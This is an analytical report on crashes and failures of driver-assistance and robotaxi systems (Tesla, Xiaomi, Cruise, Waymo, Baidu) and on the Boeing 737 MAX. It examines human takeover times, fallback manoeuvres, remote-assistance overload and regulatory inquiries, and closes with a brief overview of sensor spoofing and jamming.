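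On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. Investigators have not confirmed his account, so the crash can't yet count as a failure of either the system or its driver monitoring.

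In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 with its driver-assistance system on hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in China's Jiangxi province, killing a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car failed to detect the trailer. The official report listed over-reliance on the system and distracted driving as the primary causes.

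At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 13 seconds. The driver probably had enough distance to stop if the trailer was visible for much of that time. But the finding covers only part of the event, because the car also failed to detect a stationary truck in its own lane. China's new driver-assistance standard, due to take effect in January 2027, requires stricter monitoring of the driver.

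### The Benavides verdict

A US jury has also had to divide the blame between an inattentive driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tesla hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

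In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

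Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The victims in Benavides were bystanders who had not agreed to rely on McGee's attention, whatever risk he had accepted by switching Autopilot on.

The appeal is before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief with other groups in July 2026 opposing a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the verdict, order a new trial or at least cut the punitive damages to three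 times the compensatory damages.

The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla repeated in November that McGee's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending then.

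A verdict on one crash is weak evidence about Autopilot in general, and the appeals court may overturn it. Still, the jury's division of blame makes sense as an account of causes, because a system can make a driver's recklessness more likely or more dangerous.

### When the warning comes too late

Driver assistance requires constant supervision, so a manufacturer can say it never promised a timely alert. But drivers who receive alerts probably come to expect them, and an alert is most useful when the car can no longer sense its surroundings properly.

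When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA began examining this software in FSD in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis, EA26002, covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

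The inquiry is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

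The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Nine is a small number for a fleet of millions, but NHTSA believes that limits in how Tesla labelled its data could have led to under-reporting. It is also looking at six more recent incidents.

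Detecting poor visibility is a hard problem. The software has to determine from a camera image whether that image is good enough to drive by. As with emergency braking, a setting that detects more fog also produces more false alarms, which drivers learn to ignore. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the training data behind two versions of this software and for counts of their false alarms and misses.

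In the same letter, dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, though the title alone proves little. NHTSA also asked for any research on how quickly drivers react when they have to take over, and gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. Digital Trends still described the investigation as active in October.

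In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into more than 50 reports of traffic-safety violations by cars using FSD, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more US filings on fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. That doesn't establish that either system caused the crashes, and the public versions of the records are redacted.

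### Seventeen minutes in a Xiaomi SU7

On 29 March 2025, an SU7 electric car made by the Chinese company Xiaomi hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three people died. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. Xiaomi published an unusually detailed timeline of the crash in a statement on 1 April.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
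| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering left and pressing the brake pedal 31 percent of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The brake pedal is at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

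The driver responded about one second after the obstacle warning, and the car crashed two to four seconds after the warning. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h. At that speed, the car still had about 70 percent of the kinetic energy it had at 116 km/h.

At 116 km/h, a car covers about 64 metres in two seconds. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes about 74 metres more. A driver who takes two seconds to start braking therefore needs nearly 139 metres to stop.

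The same calculation gives the warning time a driver needs. If a car travels at speed *v* and brakes at rate *a*, and the driver takes *t* seconds to start braking, the warning must come at least *t* + *v*/2*a* seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed. Here *v*/2*a* is 2.3 seconds. A four-second warning therefore leaves the driver 1.7 seconds to start braking hard. With a two-second warning, even an instant response would not stop the car in time.

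This is a simplification. The SU7 had begun to slow by itself, and the timestamps are only accurate to the second. Steering around an obstacle can take less distance than stopping, if there is clear space beside it. An attentive driver might also have noticed the roadworks before the car detected them. Even so, the obstacle warning came too late to reliably protect a driver who was relying on it.

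### How long people take to respond

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019), the best summary of the experiments, is a meta-analysis of 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation. Mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and slower when holding a device. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone. This is a reason to question the removal of Tesla's chime, although a chime that sounds too often can lose its effect.

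Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

The table applies these times to a car at 116 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s².

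| Time until braking starts | Basis | Distance to stop | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | About the response in the Xiaomi crash | 106 m | 3.3 s |
| 2.0 s | The example above | 139 m | 4.3 s |
| 2.7 s | Average in Zhang and colleagues | 161 m | 5.0 s |
| 4.6 s | Eriksson and Stanton, no other task | 222 m | 6.9 s |
| 6.1 s | Eriksson and Stanton, reading | 271 m | 8.4 s |

The longer times probably overstate the delay in an emergency, since nobody in that experiment had a reason to hurry. The shorter times may understate it, because many of the experiments took place in simulators, where volunteers expect something to happen. The drivers in NHTSA's crash files had often spent a long time with nothing to do. A designer also has to allow for slow drivers, so an average of 2.7 seconds doesn't show that a five-second warning is long enough.

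Takeover time usually ends with the driver's first action, such as touching the brake or turning the wheel, and doesn't measure whether that action was right. A driver who looks up from a phone may start braking before realizing that the lane is closed.

### Knowing what the machine is doing

Some drivers in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation took over without realising it. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot's steering switched off but its cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane while the driver thought Autopilot was still steering. NHTSA attributed 111 crashes to this pattern. In 43 of the 55 it examined in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

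This is mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about which functions are active. More attention to the road would help, but the driver would also have to notice that the car had changed modes and know what the change meant.

What a company tells its customers affects this understanding. NHTSA considers the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors use words such as "assist". Its July letter to Tesla also lists public statements about FSD. When a user asked whether he could text while driving with it, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A Tesla post claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which is hard to reconcile with an investigation into whether it recognises fog. Tesla's website does say that drivers must supervise the system. NHTSA has asked Tesla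 to assess how well its customers' expectations match what the system can do, and this assessment would be better evidence of what drivers understand than the posts are.

Human supervision can fail even with airline pilots, who should be the best case for it because they train for failures, work in pairs and usually have more time than a driver. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people after the crews had to counteract the aircraft's automation, which was conventional software with no trained model. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 with 157.

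Boeing called it the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, which also move the tail. But if the measured angle stayed too high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

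On Flight 610, the left sensor, a replacement, read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, concluded in their 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Soon after takeoff, the captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

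The pilots were watching and had many alerts, but they had no explanation that connected the warnings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, so the pilots could not identify what was moving the tail.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the previous evening with the same fault. They switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and landed safely. Human takeover can therefore work even in these conditions, but that crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and their success was not a good reason to expect every other crew to succeed.

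Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within seconds. The NTSB examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it simulated the tail movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the pilots never faced the shaking column and conflicting instruments that the failure would also cause. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

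Like many takeover experiments in cars, the simulator test measured how quickly people respond to a clear problem, but the hard part is often finding out what the problem is.

### When the controls push back

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration had ordered that Boeing's instructions for handling an unwanted trim movement be added to the flight manual, including the use of the switches that cut off the electric trim.

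Shortly after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one stayed normal. MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew used the cutoff switches, which stopped MCAS but also left them without electric trim. They had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel. They eventually switched the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and they could not recover.

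In their 2022 final report, Ethiopia's accident investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands. The NTSB agreed that MCAS contributed, but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power and so let the speed build up. Both can be right, because slower flight would have made the trim wheel easier to turn, but a backup is weak if it works only when a crew under extreme stress also controls the plane's speed.

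Boeing later addressed this by revising the software. It now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can't move the tail so far that the pilots are unable to counter it with the control column. The last change lets the pilots keep control even if the software is wrong and no one has diagnosed the fault.

Tesla's Autopilot put up milder resistance when drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, and if they pushed through it, the automatic steering switched off. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Overcoming Autopilot's resistance didn't take unusual strength, so the comparison with the 737 MAX is limited. NHTSA was concerned that the resistance discourages drivers from taking part in driving, which makes them less ready for an emergency.

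### The case for supervised automation

These crashes are selected because supervision failed, so they can make supervision look worse than it is. People who drive without automation also look at their phones and fall asleep, and then nothing keeps the car in its lane. A driver who catches most of a system's errors may be safer with the system than without it.

Complacency doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of better automation either. Uncaught errors still become rarer if the system's error rate falls by a larger factor than the driver's miss rate rises. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours and the driver misses 5 percent of these errors, so one goes uncaught every 2,000 hours. If an improved system errs once in 10,000 hours and its bored driver misses half the errors, one goes uncaught every 20,000 hours, which is ten times better. But if the improved system errs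 once in 500 hours and the driver is just as bored, one goes uncaught every 1,000 hours, which is twice as bad as with the original system.

Tesla publishes crash rates that favour Autopilot, measured in miles driven per crash that fires an airbag or a similar device. This measure omits most crashes, as NHTSA's 18 percent figure shows. As with Waymo's figures, the comparison also depends on the benchmark, because drivers tend to use such systems on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile than on city streets. A supervised car's crash rate also measures the car and the driver together, so it can't show how safe the car would be with a less attentive driver.

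Independent comparisons have been less favourable. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. The finding doesn't show that partial automation causes crashes, and it may not apply to newer systems, but a large safety benefit would have been easier to detect.

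Driver monitoring is the manufacturers' most promising way to counter inattention. A camera can detect that a driver has looked down for several seconds, and the car can respond with louder alerts and eventually slow down. This design isn't yet the norm. When IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems in 2024, it found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS based the ratings on features such as whether the car detects that the driver's eyes are off the road and how quickly its alerts escalate, not on crash data.

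Evidence that monitoring makes drivers look at the road more often would support the premise that they are watching, but it would not test the other three premises. A driver can face forward while thinking about something else, and the Lion Air pilots crashed even though they were paying close attention.

The evidence is much better for automation that supervises the human. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (Jessica Cicchino, IIHS, 2017) found that cars with both features had about half as many crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking can cause harm, as the phantom-braking recalls show. But the driver keeps driving, so the system's safety doesn't depend on someone staying alert with nothing to do.

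## When no one is there to take over

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn. Its passengers may be asleep or too young to drive, and none of them agreed to act as a backup. Under SAE Level 4, the car is therefore fully responsible for handling a failure. Staff at the operating company can help over a mobile connection, but the car should be able to reach a safe state without them.

### From fault to standstill

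The car first has to detect that something is wrong. This is easy when a sensor stops sending data or a computer misses a routine check, but much harder when the equipment keeps producing wrong results that look plausible. Uber's car in Tempe reported no fault before it hit the pedestrian, so a fallback triggered only by a fault report would not have started.

The software then chooses a manoeuvre, such as driving slowly to a depot, pulling over to the kerb, stopping in its lane or braking hard at once. To reach a better stopping place, the car usually has to keep sensing, planning and steering for longer. A car that can no longer steer can only stop where it is. Manufacturers therefore tend to duplicate the brakes, the steering and the computer that controls them, so that the car can still get out of traffic if one of them fails.

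The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, and the car contacts the company. "Minimal" means only the lowest risk the car can still reach, which may be high. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE's definition, so that not every standstill would count. He writes that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, a lower level that still requires a human to be available.

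### Advice and driving from a distance

The industry uses "teleoperation" for two jobs. In remote assistance, a worker gives the car information or advice, and the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the worker steers and brakes over a network connection.

Waymo's "fleet response" agents remotely answer questions from the cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The car can reject an answer that its software classifies as unsafe. This blocks some bad advice, but not all, as the Austin school-bus incident showed.

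Remote driving depends much more on the connection than remote assistance does. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres during a half-second delay, and if the link drops, nobody is driving, so the car still needs an onboard fallback. Remote assistance tolerates delay better because the car can wait for an answer, although how safe that is depends on where the car waits.

### Stopped in traffic in Wuhan

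On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stalled on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang at the Chinese news service ECNS. Videos showed some of the cars on elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

The police's preliminary finding was "system failure". They said all the passengers had got out safely, no one was injured and the investigation was continuing. The number of cars is less certain. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video, while the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to the police statement.

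It is also unclear what share of the fleet stopped. The Los Angeles Times puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet in the hundreds, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000. If only a tenth of the cars stopped, the fact that the rest kept running would be an important clue to the cause.

One passenger saw a message on the car's screen saying that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out. Others were afraid to leave because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

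The best-known explanation is that the cars lost contact with a cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported this in July in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), without naming a source. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a customer-service worker also told a passenger that there was a network failure. The two accounts agree, but the worker may know little about the cause, and "system failure" is too vague to confirm either account.

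Baidu resumed service in some outer districts in August, but by 5 September it had published neither a cause nor its corrections, FintecDaily reported. Wuhan's transport bureau had said in April that the findings would become public. On 18 August, Apollo Go added a risk notice to its app that lists network failures, lost communications and hacking among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. The notice shows that the company considers a lost connection foreseeable, but it doesn't explain what happened in March.

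Stopping removes the car's own kinetic energy, but traffic behind can still hit it. 凤凰网科技 reported several rear-end collisions in Wuhan, which is compatible with the police statement that no one was injured.

The danger also grows with time, so a stop in a fast lane is safe only if somebody moves the car soon. If 1,000 vehicles approach in the lane each hour and one driver in 20,000 fails to notice a stationary car soon enough, a one-minute stop exposes the car to about 17 drivers, and the chance of a collision is less than one in 1,000. Over two hours, 2,000 drivers approach and the chance rises to almost 10 percent. If 100 cars stopped for that long, nine or ten collisions would be likely. These figures probably overstate the risk on a busy road, because real traffic slows down once a queue forms.

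If the press account is right, a better response was available. A car that has lost its connection but can still detect its surroundings and steer could drive itself to the shoulder or leave the expressway. China's draft rules on automated driving take the same approach to a lost connection.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

A crash in San Francisco shows why leaving the lane isn't always right either. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in its suspension order later that month that the car had travelled about 20 feet (six metres) and reached 7 mph.

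Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. In a report published in January 2024, they found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. The software briefly detected the woman's legs in a camera image but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

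A car that has just hit something needs positive evidence that the road beneath it is clear before it moves, because dragging a person is far worse than blocking a lane. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. Pulling over is still a reasonable response to a scraped door, and Cruise had good reason not to leave its cars in the road, since San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about driverless cars blocking its crews.

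In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Cruise estimated in its NHTSA filing that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only a few million miles without a driver by then, so road trials would probably not have revealed the flaw.

The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding the pull-over from its account of the crash. Cruise disputed the agency's claim that the video it showed them ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. It did not find that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it strongly criticised the company's leadership. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and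 the company eventually ceased operations.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped at intersections.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and takes a turn, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

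Smith had also considered whether the outage had cut off wireless communication or the cars had rejected the advice they received. He suggested, too, that remote-help systems could be bad at sorting and assigning requests when demand exceeds capacity. Waymo's account supports overload as the main cause, but it is the company's own and gives no figures for staff or waiting times.

Public records give a better idea of the scale. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, or roughly one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed. Gridlock probably caused some of these stops. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the calls.

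At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but that Lurie was still asking at about 8:24 p.m. whether the cars were off the roads.

Waymo then began updating its cars with information about regional outages so they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency planning and more training for emergency crews. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it removes a human check from some crossings, so its safety depends on how often that check caught mistakes.

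It also covers only one kind of city-wide event. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

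### Why remote help runs out

A small team can look after many cars because the cars seldom need help at the same moment. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and five workers, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. These numbers are invented, except for the fleet size. The cars make 400 requests an hour, and the workers can answer 600. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula for a call centre gives an average wait of about six seconds.

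Now a power cut makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes. At first, requests arrive at a rate of 2,400 an hour, four times what the workers can answer. Because a waiting car sends no new requests, the queue levels off when the cars still moving make 600 requests an hour. At that point, 200 cars are moving and 600 are waiting, each for an hour. The queue gets almost two-thirds of the way to that level in the first 20 minutes.

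When a team is overloaded, the average wait, including the time a worker spends on the request, is *Ns*/*c* − *T*, where *N* is the number of cars, *s* the time a worker spends on each request, *c* the number of workers and *T* the time a car drives between requests. In the example, the average wait is 800 × 0.5 ÷ 5 − 20 = 60 minutes.

| Conditions during the power cut | Average wait | Cars waiting |
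|---|---|---|
| Five workers, 30 seconds per request, a request every 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 600 |
| Ten workers instead of five | 20 minutes | 400 |
| A minute per request instead of 30 seconds | 140 minutes | 700 |
| A request every 40 minutes instead of every 20 | 40 minutes | 400 |

Even 20 workers would barely keep up, and 15 of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. An operator can instead train other employees to help in an emergency, or reduce the number of questions, as Waymo's update does. If the cars went back to sending questions once every two hours, the original five workers would be enough.

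The model leaves out ways an operator can recover. A worker might send one instruction to many cars, and the company can stop accepting rides, as Waymo did. The model also leaves out how stranded cars block each other. Smith noticed in images of the San Francisco jams that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. When this happens, answering the cars' requests in the order they arrive wastes effort, because a blocked car can't act on advice until the car in front has moved.

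After the outage, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, called on the government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters story that Cyprus Mail republished. A backup team can help only if the cars can reach it, so it needs a separate connection as well as extra staff.

The three cases call for different protections.

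| Case | What the cars shared | What went wrong | Would more remote staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | The same flawed software, though one unusual collision triggered it in one car | The fallback manoeuvre itself caused harm | No, because the car did not wait for advice before moving |
| San Francisco, 2025 | A power cut and one pool of remote workers | Requests overwhelmed the workers | Yes, but it would probably have taken many more |
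| Wuhan, 2026 | Possibly a connection to a cloud platform | Cars stopped in live lanes | Not if the connection had failed, though more road crews would have |

Going by the available explanations, backup components in each car would not have prevented any of these failures. Cruise needed to test pulling over as a manoeuvre that could itself be dangerous. Waymo needed to plan for many cars requesting help at once. Baidu's cars, if they did lose their connection, needed a way to leave the road without it.

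### Cars without a steering wheel

People had to remove about 60 Waymo cars from San Francisco's streets by hand after the power cut, according to GSMinfo. Waymo's Jaguars have a steering wheel and pedals, so a trained person can drive one away. Tesla has built vehicles without those controls, and so has Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zoox said that mirrors, windshield wipers, a defroster and a foot brake make sense only for human drivers and so have no purpose in a vehicle that no human will ever drive. The argument is strong while the car is moving, because a passenger may have no licence, may not be watching the road, and could cause a crash by grabbing the wheel in alarm. Research on takeover times gives little reason to expect a startled passenger to do better than a driver.

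After a breakdown, the person who needs the controls is usually a police officer, a firefighter or a recovery worker. A mechanical brake and steering wheel can still work when the driving software fails. Without them, a crew has to tow the car away or rely on its electronics.

As a partial substitute, emergency workers can move Tesla's two-seat Cybercab with its touchscreen after identifying themselves to a camera on the door pillar, according to Tesla's guide for emergency crews, as described in UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. This could be quicker than towing, but it requires a working screen, identity check and motors, and a fault that strands the car might disable them too. A robotaxi without pedals therefore needs a recovery method that doesn't share a power supply, computer or network connection with the system that failed.

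The crash record so far doesn't settle the dispute. NHTSA data published on 16 November 2026 list eight Cybercab crashes, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. Four involved driverless cars moving at less than 5 mph and caused no injuries. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, including one travelling at 53 mph. The two groups drove at different speeds and on different roads, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the value of a steering wheel.

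### The federal Cybercab inquiry

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. In 2022 Zoox certified that its vehicle met the federal safety standards. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that NHTSA questioned this and that Zoox changed course after about two years of deadlock. Zoox asked for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windshield wipers (NHTSA, 2026). In July 2026 it received a commercial exemption, limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. Volny.centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* reports that Zoox also had to remove or cover its claims of full compliance.

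Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned and certified the Cybercab as compliant. It began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the data behind Tesla's certification and whether Tesla treated some standards as inapplicable.

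It is hardest for Tesla to explain how the car meets the brake standard, because that standard requires a foot control. On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. One asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the whole response confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can still require a public version.

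Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the Cybercab does not comply with the standards under any reasonable reading, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Tesla's position may become easier to defend, because NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles designed only for automated driving. The Next Web suggests Tesla may therefore be ahead of a rule change rather than breaking a settled rule. But NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them.

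The dispute is about compliance, so its outcome won't establish how well the Cybercab drives. A car that breaks the brake-pedal rule could still stop reliably, and meeting every equipment standard wouldn't prevent it from misjudging a pedestrian. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to EVwire, and it can still order recalls of unsafe systems.

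The inquiry was still open on 3 December 2026, when Elon Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to private buyers that month. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that Tesla had not finished the software that would keep an owner's car from getting stuck with no way to rescue it. Musk expected the software within a week or two.

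## False signals that deceive or blind the sensors

Someone beside the road can interfere with a driverless car's sensors by sending them light or radio waves. The car needs those sensors even to stop safely, because it has to detect the shoulder before it can pull over.

### Spoofing, jamming and ordinary faults

Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal, which might make a car's radar report a stopped truck on an empty road. Jamming overwhelms or blinds the sensor so that it gives no usable reading, and the radar might then miss a real truck. Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing, but the car then has to operate without the sensor.

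Neither attack requires a faulty sensor, whereas the false angle of attack on the Lion Air 737 MAX came from a miscalibrated one.

Spoofing makes a measurement false before any model uses it, while an adversarial example causes the model to misinterpret its input. For example, a camera can record an altered road sign accurately and the trained model can still misread it. Neither attack requires a fault. The two overlap in cameras, since an attacker can project an image that both imitates an object and forms a pattern chosen to confuse the model.

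### Satellite positioning

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS, broadcast signals stamped with the time of transmission. A receiver uses the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and the exact time. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a small timing error produces a large position error.

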